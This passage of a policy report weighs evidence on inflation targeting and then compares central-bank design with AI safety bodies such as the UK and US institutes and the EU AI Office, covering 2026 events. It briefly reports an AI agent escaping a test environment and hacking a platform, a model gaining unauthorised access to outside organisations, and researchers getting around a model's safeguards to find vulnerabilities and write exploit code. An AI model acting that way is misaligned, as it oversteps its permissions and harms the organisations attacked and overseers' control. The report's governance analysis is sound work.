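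Most of the other thirteen countries also had some kind of anchor. Eight were preparing to join the euro, which required low inflation. Ball and Sheridan's result is therefore evidence that a formal target had little advantage over other serious commitments against inflation. It is not evidence of how a target compares with no commitment. Two decades later, Kiley and Mishkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Inflation Targeting from the 1990s to 2020s*, still accepted that countries with formal targets had not done substantially better than the United States and the euro area, whose central banks followed many of the same practices informally.

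With only twenty countries, a test could also miss a real benefit. The economist Petra Geraats argues that tests of this kind lack the statistical power to tell "an oasis from a mirage". Ball and Sheridan's margin of error, which runs from a reduction in inflation of about 1.3 percentage points to an increase of about 0.2, supports her argument. It includes a reduction of one point, which would be well worth having.

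Later research used many more countries and still found mixed results. In *Settling the Inflation Targeting Debate*, Balima, Kilama and Tapsoba (2017) combined 8,059 estimates from 113 studies. They found signs of publication bias, in which authors and journals favour some results over others. After correcting for it, they concluded that targeting lowers average inflation and makes output growth steadier, but has no significant effect on the variability of inflation or on average growth. This is the best statistical support for the regime, though the correction can't fix any weakness the original studies share, such as a failure to deal with self-selection.

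*Macro Effects of Formal Adoption of Inflation Targeting* reports that inflation fell in every country that adopted a target before 2000, but in only about half of those that adopted one later. It also compares each adopter with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of non-adopters chosen to resemble that country before adoption. By this test, about a third of adopters gained significantly. In a later column, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, the same researchers judge that the credit given to targeting "has run ahead of the evidence".

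### What investors expected ten years ahead

Average inflation depends on much besides the central bank. Long-run inflation expectations are a more direct test of inflation targeting, because a target is supposed to anchor them. In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson used bond prices to measure these expectations in the United States, Britain and Sweden.

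Governments in all three countries sell both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. The difference between their interest rates shows how much compensation investors want for bearing inflation. Comparing bonds that mature in nine and ten years isolates this compensation for the single year that begins nine years from now. The effect of a surprise in this month's inflation figure should have worn off by then. If the surprise still changes compensation for that year, investors must think current inflation may affect inflation a decade later, or at least the risk of it.

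Gürkaynak and colleagues compared each official figure with forecasts made a few days earlier and measured how far inflation compensation moved on the day of release.

| Country and period | Inflation target | Who set interest rates | Change in distant inflation compensation after a typical upward surprise in core prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2005 | None | The Federal Reserve | +0.015 points |
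| Britain, 1993–April 1997 | Yes | The Chancellor | +0.026 points |
| Britain, July 1998–2005 | Yes | The Bank of England | −0.008 points (not significant) |
| Sweden, 1996–2005 | Yes | The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank | −0.003 points (not significant) |

The movements are tiny, but new figures come out every month and their effects can add up. In the United States, five of the seven kinds of news in the study moved distant inflation compensation significantly. In Britain after the Bank of England became independent, only retail sales did, and in the opposite direction from what unanchored expectations would imply.

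Before 1997, British investors also revised their views of distant inflation after single interest rate decisions. A surprise increase of one percentage point lowered distant inflation compensation by about 0.6 points. In September 1994 the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, unexpectedly raised rates before inflation had become a problem, and long-term interest rates fell. The Economist's explanation was that markets had doubted his commitment to the target. After the Bank of England became independent in 1997, surprise decisions had no clear effect on distant compensation, presumably because investors no longer needed such reassurance.

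This is stronger evidence for targeting than the data on average inflation, but it comes from only three countries over a calm period. It also conflicts with the surveys of Castelnuovo and colleagues, in which American expectations were as steady as any. Forecasters may have been calmer than investors, who also demand payment for risk. The British result also did not last. Bundick, Smith and Van der Meer (2024) repeated the exercise for January 2004 to May 2021 in *Maintaining the Anchor* and found that distant British interest rates responded to surprises in inflation. They attribute the difference to the period rather than the method.

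### The surge of 2021 to 2023

All these studies used data from years when inflation was low or falling. The surge that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a much harder test, and it hit countries with and without targets at about the same time.

*Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge* (Imam and Poghosyan, 2025) compares 33 countries with formal targets and 37 without, using quarterly data from 2019 to 2024. Average inflation peaked at roughly 9% in both groups. Over the whole period it was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the targeting countries, but many of them started with higher inflation. Relative to each country's own average, inflation rose by a similar amount in both groups. It fell faster in 2023 in the countries without targets, and the two groups' rates had converged by the end of the period.

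Central banks with inflation targets raised interest rates by more than those without. Economic growth slowed by about the same amount in both groups, and professional forecasts also followed similar patterns.

| Average change from 2019–21 to 2022–24, in percentage points | Countries with targets | Countries without targets |
|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation | +3.1 | +2.8 |
| Forecast for the current year | +3.9 | +3.4 |
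| Forecast for the next year | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Forecasts two, five and ten years ahead | Little change | Little change |

Imam and Poghosyan left out five targeting countries, including Turkey, because their inflation was already above 10% before the shock. They reasoned that such countries were hardly targeting inflation in practice. The exclusion is sensible, but it favours the targeters, so it cannot explain why they did no better.

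Sinyakov, Chernyadyev and Morozov, who were partly defending the Bank of Russia's inflation target, replied that the two groups were not very different. In 22 of the 37 countries without a formal target, the central bank has price stability as an official goal, and central banks in both groups fought inflation by raising rates. They also argue that part of the targeters' larger increase was catching up, since their rates had been lower before 2022. They say that showing targeting fails would require examples of countries that ignored inflation or fought it by other means and did just as well.

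The reply works as a defense of fighting inflation, but not of the formal targeting regime. If central banks without an official target behaved like targeters and got the same results, the official target added little in this episode.

The comparison also does not fully control for geography. Imam and Poghosyan argue that measuring each country against its own average does so, but this removes only lasting differences between countries, and dependence on Russian gas mattered far more after the invasion than before. If the targeting countries were more exposed to expensive energy, they may have handled a harder shock as well as other countries handled a milder one.

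Bundick and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from bond market data. They applied nearly the same test as Gürkaynak and colleagues to nine advanced economies that target inflation. Peak inflation ranged from 3.4% in Switzerland to 10.2% in Sweden. During the surge, surprises in inflation had no statistically significant effect on distant interest rates or inflation compensation in any of the nine. The estimated effect was smaller than before the surge in five of them, including Britain.

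The period was short, which makes a weak effect hard to detect, and the Swiss result changes after accounting for energy prices. But when Bundick and colleagues simulated an economy in which inflation expectations became unanchored, their test detected the change with only 45 months of data. The test would probably have detected a serious loss of confidence if it had occurred in several countries at once.

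They also found that inflation fell with very little rise in unemployment, unlike in the early 1980s. In their model, central banks would have faced higher inflation, higher unemployment or both if expectations had drifted. The estimate depends on the model, and some of the fall in inflation would have happened anyway as energy prices and supply chains recovered.

All nine economies had inflation targets, so this study can't show that economies without them did worse. *Monetary policy frameworks away from the ELB* (De Fiore, Mojon and colleagues, 2023) found that inflation expectations stayed well anchored in advanced economies whatever their monetary framework, which agrees with Imam and Poghosyan.

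### Did the regime fail or work?

British inflation reached 11.1% and was outside the limits that trigger a letter for about two and a half years. Willem Buiter, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, called his 2023 article on the episode "The widespread failure of central banks to control inflation". Many central banks waited because they at first thought the rise would be temporary. Sinyakov and colleagues cite research by Kristin Forbes and others concluding that the delay significantly raised the price level and led to public discontent.

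A period of above-target inflation raises the price level permanently, because an inflation target doesn't require the central bank to undo past mistakes. If inflation runs at 8% for two years and then returns to 2%, prices stay about 12% higher than if it had been 2% throughout. Anyone whose pay has not caught up is still poorer, even though inflation is back on target.

Kiley and Mishkin judge that inflation-targeting central banks "on balance, managed well" the shocks of the pandemic and the earlier financial crisis. On this view, the central banks had committed to bringing inflation back to near 2% and keeping people confident that it would return, rather than to holding it there every month. Both happened in most rich countries, without the deep recession that Volcker needed to lower inflation in the United States.

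The second reading fits better with what Bernanke and Mishkin meant by constrained discretion. But it is an easy test to pass if nobody specifies how long inflation may stay away from target, and two and a half years is long even for a flexible regime. The strongest evidence for success is that long-run inflation expectations stayed steady, but they also did so in countries without formal targets, so this can't show that the target was responsible.

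Central banks' actions probably mattered as much as their announcements. Bundick and colleagues estimated how strongly investors expected each central bank to respond to inflation. After August 2020, investors expected a weaker response from most of the banks, and the expected response grew stronger only as inflation rose. Because investors' views of other central banks changed in much the same way as their views of the Federal Reserve, the Fed's new 2020 strategy is a poor explanation for its slow start in raising rates. A published inflation target may have given the banks some time, but they still had to raise rates.

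### A second shock within five years

The energy shock of 2026 is a test of whether that confidence has lasted. In August, an investor commentary from Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that inflation was above target in most major markets but long-term expectations remained well anchored. This is much weaker evidence than the studies above, and energy prices have risen further since.

Britain entered this shock in a worse position than the last one. Inflation had been near 2% for most of the decade before 2021, but people now have recent experience of fast-rising prices. The Bank of England warned in November that this experience may have made firms quicker to raise prices and workers more likely to bargain for higher wages. Headline inflation was also already around levels that have drawn more public attention in the past. Services inflation and wage growth, which had been falling before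 the war, had levelled off.

Each long overshoot gives people another reason to doubt the target, though this does not mean that long-run expectations have moved away from it. Researchers will need several more years of data to tell whether two overshoots in quick succession did lasting damage.

### Which part did the work?

Kiley and Mishkin define inflation targeting by five elements: a public numerical target, a commitment to price stability as the main goal, decisions based on a wide range of information, openness about plans, and accountability for results. Countries often adopted several of these together, and many made their central banks independent at about the same time. A study that compares countries that target inflation with those that don't therefore measures the combined effect of these changes. If every country introduced a target, an independent bank and a duty to explain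 misses in the same year, no statistical method could separate their effects.

Finding countries for comparison is also getting harder. In Kiley and Mishkin's table of selected advanced economies, only Denmark, Hong Kong and Iceland are outside the targeting group in 2023. Denmark and Hong Kong manage their exchange rates instead.

A few governments changed one important feature at a time. Britain is the most useful case, because its government adopted a target almost five years before it gave up control of interest rates. Gürkaynak and colleagues traced how inflation compensation at distant horizons moved around three British decisions, and Bundick and colleagues report evidence on the American decision.

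| Decision | What stayed the same | Compensation for inflation about ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Britain adopts an inflation target, October 1992 | The Chancellor sets interest rates | No noticeable fall |
| Britain announces independence for the Bank, May 1997 | There is already an inflation target | Falls by 0.75 points in one day |
| Britain changes the price index and the target, December 2003 | The Bank sets interest rates | Rises by about 0.4 points |
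| The Federal Reserve announces a 2% goal, January 2012 | The Fed sets interest rates | Stops reacting to inflation surprises |

The first two rows suggest that investors cared more about who set interest rates than about the published target. The third suggests that the target mattered once they trusted the bank. The official target fell from 2.5% to 2%, but the new index usually showed lower inflation, so the change effectively raised the target by a little less than half a point. Investors' compensation for inflation rose by almost exactly that much. The American case also suggests that a target matters once investors trust the bank, since the Fed was already independent when it adopted a numerical target.

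Each of these episodes has another possible explanation. In September 1992 the pound had dropped out of Europe's system of linked exchange rates, and distant inflation compensation had jumped by about 2.5 points in a week. Bernanke and several co-authors, whom Ball and Sheridan quote, thought the target helped stop inflation from taking off again, and a target can do that without lowering expectations on the day it is announced. In May 1997 a new government had just taken office, so investors may have been relieved about its intentions in general. After 2012 American inflation was low for years, so investors had little reason to worry.

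The broader evidence on central bank independence is less favorable. Imam and Poghosyan grouped countries by their central banks' legal independence. From 2019 to early 2022, inflation was lower and steadier where independence was greater. It then rose significantly more in those countries during 2022, and the gap closed only in late 2023. Imam and Poghosyan suggest that trusted central banks waited too long to respond because they relied on anchored expectations. Independent central banks may also be more common in countries that depended on Russian energy, so the comparison does not show that independence made inflation worse.

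The effects of other features are even harder to judge. Bundick and colleagues saw no sign that choosing a point target or a range, or having other goals such as employment, affected how well inflation expectations stayed anchored, but nine countries are too few to rule out a difference. Britain introduced its open letters in the same 1997 reforms that made the Bank of England independent, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

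An institution that borrows one or two of these features can't assume it will get the results of all of them. Britain tried a partial version between 1992 and 1997, with a public target but no independent central bank. Inflation stayed low, but long-term expectations remained well above the target of 2.5%.

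## What AI safety bodies decide today, and which of a central bank's advantages they lack

A central bank has a public goal, expert staff and the power to act on what they find. No AI safety body has all three to the same degree. The British and American testing institutes have experts but cannot stop a release. American officials restricted releases in the summer of 2026 without a published standard for doing so. The EU's AI Office comes closest, though it gained its main powers only in August.

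### Who judges AI systems

| Body | Who sets its goal | What it may decide | Who can overrule or dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | What to test, if developers agree | Ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Commerce secretary, within presidential orders | What to test, if developers agree | The Commerce secretary and the president |
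| EU AI Office | The EU's AI Act | What information and access to demand, and what fixes to require | The European Commission, which it belongs to, and the EU courts |
| Company safety teams | The company | Whatever the company lets them decide | Executives and the board |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | The company, within the accord | What to report about safety | The company that hires them |

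The British government set up its institute inside the science department in 2023. The institute depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the groups that tried to break the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, before its launch in June. If the institute had found a serious flaw, it could have warned Anthropic and ministers, but it had no legal power to delay the release.

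CAISI is in much the same position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover other leading developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

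Politicians can also change what these institutes are for. Both began as "safety institutes", but in 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the US Commerce secretary removed "Safety" from the American institute's name and gave it a new mission. A Chancellor can change the Bank of England's goal just as easily, but the new goal is still a number that outsiders can compare with results.

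The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. According to the law firm WSGR, it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Parliament and the member governments set the Office's goal when they passed the AI Act, but did not express it as a number. The European Commission says that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". How much risk is acceptable remains a matter of judgment. The Act's best-known number, 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, only helps determine which models fall under the strictest rules.

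The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software, had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

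In September, a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It would need evidence to do so, and the AI Office has few people to gather it. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

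The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as "morally binding" and says legislation could follow.

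The companies agreed on 3 December to a first set of deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". It is also to announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

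The auditors could therefore start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to accounting rules that somebody else wrote, and investors can sue over false accounts. An AI auditor who reports bad news under the accord has neither protection so far. A chief executive who overrules an internal team breaks no law, whereas a British Chancellor would need Parliament's approval to overrule the Bank of England for more than 28 days.

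### Discretion without published limits

None of these bodies made the most consequential American decisions of 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that called for a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

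The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. It also created no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to hold the government to the 30 days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

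The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, part of the same government department that had just forced Fable 5 off the market, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

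The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department based its decision on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, work with the government on future releases and disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Another developer cannot tell from these promises how strong its own safeguards must be.

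Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July.

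In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order had called for, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who may see it. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, Conner argues that companies can hardly treat a request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already criticised the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

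The decision to withdraw Fable 5 may have been right. Anthropic's account comes from an interested party, the government may have known things it could not publish, and Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. But Conner points out that the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over a separate dispute with the Department of Defense. Outsiders cannot tell whether the controls were a response to danger or part of that dispute. Somebody who suspects the Bank of England of keeping rates low to please the government can at least compare inflation with the 2% target.

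The government has good reason to keep its hacking test questions secret, since attackers might learn from them and developers could train their models to get the desired score. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know who decides, how long a review may take or what a developer must do to end a restriction. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a clear and transparent process.

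### An outcome that people can measure

Publishing a goal and some limits would fix part of this. But inflation targeting also relies on conditions that no law can create overnight.

| Condition | Monetary policy | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed and measurable outcome | Yes, inflation | In part, through incident counts and test results |
| Frequent feedback | Yes, every month | For common misuse, but not for rare disasters |
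| Errors that can be reversed | Mostly | Only while the developer controls every copy of the model |
| Losses of similar size on both sides | Roughly | Not for the worst risks |
| An instrument the body controls | Yes, the interest rate | In part in the EU, and hardly at all for the testing institutes |
| Information of its own | Yes | In part, but most of it comes from developers |
| A known range of shocks | Roughly, from decades of data | No |

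People who disagree about British monetary policy can still start from the same inflation figure. AI safety has no comparable measure. Incidents are the most natural thing to count, but the summer's hacking cases were two incidents if counted by company and four if counted by organisation attacked. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than a careless one, so a rising count may mean better monitoring. There is also no agreed way to add a break-in at a software company to an answer that helps somebody make a weapon, whereas price statisticians can weight bread and rent by what households spend on them.

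Test results are easier to produce. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The model therefore stayed below OpenAI's own "critical" threshold. But OpenAI concedes that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

A test result is therefore more like the money supply than like inflation. In Switzerland, the monetary base stopped being a good guide to inflation in 1988, when a new payment system changed the link between the two. New tools could similarly change the link between a model's test score and the harm it does.

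Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act. A shared scale would help, but it measures how serious a flaw is, not the damage that follows, and companies would be scoring their own products.

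Getting feedback is the greater difficulty for rare disasters. Suppose a careful safety body keeps the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year, and a careless one lets it reach 3%. The careful body has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 74% chance. A clean decade is only about 1.2 times as likely under the careful body, so it is very weak evidence of which kind a country has. The ratio would reach 20 only after about 147 years. A central bank gets inflation figures every month, and can see the effects of a bad decision within a couple of years.

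Feedback on common misuse is much faster, because people constantly try to get around safeguards and developers can count how often they succeed. But if a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Whether that matters depends on how quickly the developer notices and how useful the answer is. Anthropic says the few answers its new filter misses would lack the detail an attacker needs.

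### The cost of being wrong

A central bank that raises its interest rate by mistake can cut it at the next meeting. Some of the damage remains, since firms that fail in a recession may never reopen and an overshoot of inflation leaves prices permanently higher. But later decisions can probably contain the harm from any single rate decision.

Withdrawing an AI model can be quick too, if it runs only on its developer's computers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the directive arrived and restored it 19 days later. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy the model, and a recall will not remove the copies. Switching off a model also does not return stolen data.

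The two kinds of mistake also differ in size. In the loss function for inflation, one point above the target is exactly as bad as one point below. Suppose instead that wrongly blocking a safe model costs D, wrongly allowing a dangerous one costs H, and the chance that the model is dangerous is p. A body that wants the lowest expected loss should block the model when

p > D/(D + H).

If H and D are equal, it should block only if danger is more likely than not. If H is 99 times D, it should block at any risk above 1%, and if H is 999 times D, at any risk above 0.1%. Choosing H relative to D is much like choosing λ in monetary policy, because both are judgments about what society should risk for the sake of something else. But reasonable opinions differ far more about H relative to D. In the earlier example of a four-point shock, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 raised the best inflation overshoot from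 0.8 points to 2. People who think AI could cause a global disaster and people who think it is ordinary software may differ about H by a factor of a thousand.

Small probabilities are also hard to establish. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100 uses needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and about 3,000 for once in 1,000. Running 3,000 jailbreak attempts is practical, but nobody can run 3,000 realistic trials of releasing a model to the world.

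Blocking is not always the safe choice, because D may be large. Anthropic said that the June directive took away a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's point about defenders also matters, because if attackers already have a tool of similar strength, keeping a better one from the people who repair software could make computer systems less secure.

### Instruments and information

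The Bank of England sets Bank Rate itself and can move it by a quarter of a point. The British and American institutes have no comparable instrument. The EU AI Office has several, but it can withdraw a model only from the EU market, and no Western body can stop a Chinese developer from releasing one in China. The instrument the Commerce Department used in June was powerful but imprecise, since a rule about foreigners cut off everybody.

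Developers do have finer instruments. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group before the public. Anthropic can adjust how cautious its filters are. It made them more cautious for Fable 5 than for earlier models to reduce the chance of missing a harmful request, and they block many more harmless requests as a result. But a safety body doesn't operate these controls itself, so it has to persuade or order the developer to use them. Controls on release also do little about an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

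Information is arguably the most important difference for delegation theory. A government delegates to a central bank because the bank knows more than ministers about the economy. Athey and colleagues found that if the bank's private information is unimportant and its temptation to inflate is strong, it should have no discretion. In AI, the developer is usually the best-informed party, and it also profits from release. A safety body that sees only what the developer chooses to show has little private information to justify discretion, and ministers might do as well with a simple rule.

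The bodies have some information of their own. A public institute that tests several companies' models can compare them more easily than any single developer can. Intelligence agencies may know what foreign hackers are attempting. The EU AI Office can demand documents and access. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a secure channel through which people working with developers can report violations.

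American testers depend more on companies' goodwill. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to its models, staff to work beside their evaluators, and computing power for their research. This should improve the tests, but a company that provides such help can also withdraw it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

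### Shocks that nobody has seen before

A central bank cannot predict the next energy shock, but it knows roughly what one looks like. Inflation of 11% in 2022 badly surprised people used to 2%, but Britain had seen higher inflation in the 1970s. A government can use that history to estimate how often inflation will leave a band, although Bean's estimate for Britain was wrong for the first ten years.

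AI safety bodies have no such history. The administration wrote its June order after Anthropic announced in April that an earlier Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities, and the order defines covered models by their hacking abilities alone. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at designing dangerous biological viruses. The order may still be a reasonable response to the current danger, but Milton Friedman's money rule also looked reasonable until new kinds of payment appeared that he had not expected.

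He and his colleagues studied a principal who relies on a moderately biased agent and knows only the range of possible states. They proved that placing a fixed limit on the agent's choices gives the principal no better worst-case guarantee than leaving the agent completely free. For advanced AI, even the range of possible states is in dispute.

### Central banks also began badly

Somebody could object that this comparison sets young institutions against mature ones. Central banks also began with poor measures and disputed models, and none would have a target today if governments had waited for agreement. The Phillips curve misled American officials, the Bundesbank often missed its money targets, and estimates of the output gap are still poor.

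Inflation targeting became popular partly because it requires only a goal and a willingness to adjust, not a correct theory of the economy. An AI safety body could likewise start work without a settled theory of how AI models become dangerous.

It is less convincing about measures. Britain and the United States have published figures for consumer prices since around the time of the First World War, some seventy years before New Zealand adopted the first inflation target. Statisticians argued about what to include, and Britain changed its target index as late as 2003, but it was clear in 1975 that inflation was too high. Central banks could correct bad models because the results were visible and countries recovered from the mistakes.

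AI safety bodies can probably learn from mistakes with jailbreaks and everyday hacking, where attempts are frequent and most failures are small. They could start with rough measures and improve them, as central banks did. Learning from mistakes is not acceptable for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, and a long period without one would teach them little. The testing institutes have existed only since 2023, too short a time to have had such a period.

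## Which design features could carry over to AI safety bodies

### Proposals to borrow from central banks

People have suggested something like a central bank for AI since at least 2023. That June, the Marketplace radio programme *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023) suggested the idea because central banks share expertise and so respond to a crisis in similar ways. In August, *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a paper from the consultancy Eurasia Group, compared AI governance with global financial oversight, which it described as "operating largely above normal politics".

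In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for threats to the world's financial system. Governments would keep a final veto. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* compares the board's job to how financial authorities handle monetary policy. The comparison is loose because the board's goal would be geopolitical stability, which is even harder to measure than financial stability.

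The American proposals of 2026 are more detailed and mostly concern who would control the regulator. In April, Lumiere (2026) proposed in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* a safety commission with its own funding and, like the Federal Reserve's board, seven members serving 14-year terms. The Supreme Court later ruled that presidents may fire the heads of most independent agencies. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, still sees a good argument for independence but doubts that Congress can now provide it. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to remove commissioners without cause, but admits that nobody could enforce this. The promise would therefore have the same weakness as a bare promise of zero inflation.

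Others would put the independent part outside government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points to accounting. From 1973, the profession wrote international accounting standards. In 2001 the board that sets them became a full-time body whose members gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto the board's membership but has had no other power over it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers FINRA as a model. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. In the AI version, independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and only the board could remove them.

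Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, argues that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the bond issuers who paid for credit ratings before 2008. Thomas's board would also be less insulated than it looks, because the president would control the supervising agency, which would approve the board's rules and budget and could veto new members.

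*Who Can Say No?* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that no single organisation controls frontier AI, because models, computing power and applications are spread across organisations and countries. On this view, several bodies with separate powers should watch one another. A central bank does not face this problem because it alone issues its currency.

The proposal closest to constrained discretion, Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), borrows from banking regulation. Under the international Basel III rules, supervisors can require banks to hold more capital against losses during a credit boom. They start from a published figure for how far the ratio of credit to GDP has risen above its usual level. They must respond to the figure in public, but they make the final decision. Mehta calls this "guided discretion" and would apply it to the models that developers use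 internally. A published index would track how fast AI capabilities were advancing, and a public coordinator would have to give reasons for tightening safety requirements or leaving them unchanged.

Mehta's index would guide the use of an instrument, so it resembles Taylor's formula more than an inflation target. There is no desired growth rate for AI capabilities comparable to a 2% inflation target. Mehta also lists ways the banking analogy fails. Surges in AI take weeks or quarters instead of years, no market price continuously reflects a developer's risk, and nobody can repair a failure afterwards as a central bank can by lending.

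### Six features of the monetary model

None of these proposals goes through inflation targeting feature by feature, so the verdicts in the table are this report's own.

| Feature | What it does in monetary policy | What it needs | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal set by elected government, with freedom below it | Leaves values to politicians and interest rates to experts | A goal that politicians can state clearly | In altered form, as a statement of acceptable risk |
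| Numerical limit or band | Shows when inflation has strayed | An outcome that somebody else measures | In altered form, as a limit on estimated risk |
| Duty to explain when a limit is passed | Puts the bank's reasons on record | A limit that the bank cannot change | Almost whole, if the explanation comes before release |
| Published forecasts and votes | Let outsiders check members' judgment | Frequent results and a committee | In altered form, for common failures only |
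| Open override | Lets the government take over at a political price | A law that requires publicity | Whole for blocking a model, altered for releasing one |
| Protected terms | Stop ministers from removing an official over an unwelcome decision | An outsider who checks the reasons for dismissal | Whole in Britain, but hardly at all for American public agencies |

### The goal and the number

Debelle and Fischer argued that elected politicians should set the inflation target, as the Chancellor does for the Bank of England, because the target depends on what society wants. The acceptable risk of a catastrophe also depends on what society wants, but AI companies currently make much of that decision themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks each developer to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

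At least one company accepts that this should change. OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) that society should make such decisions "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. In its later blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that the federal government set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework and require independent checks.

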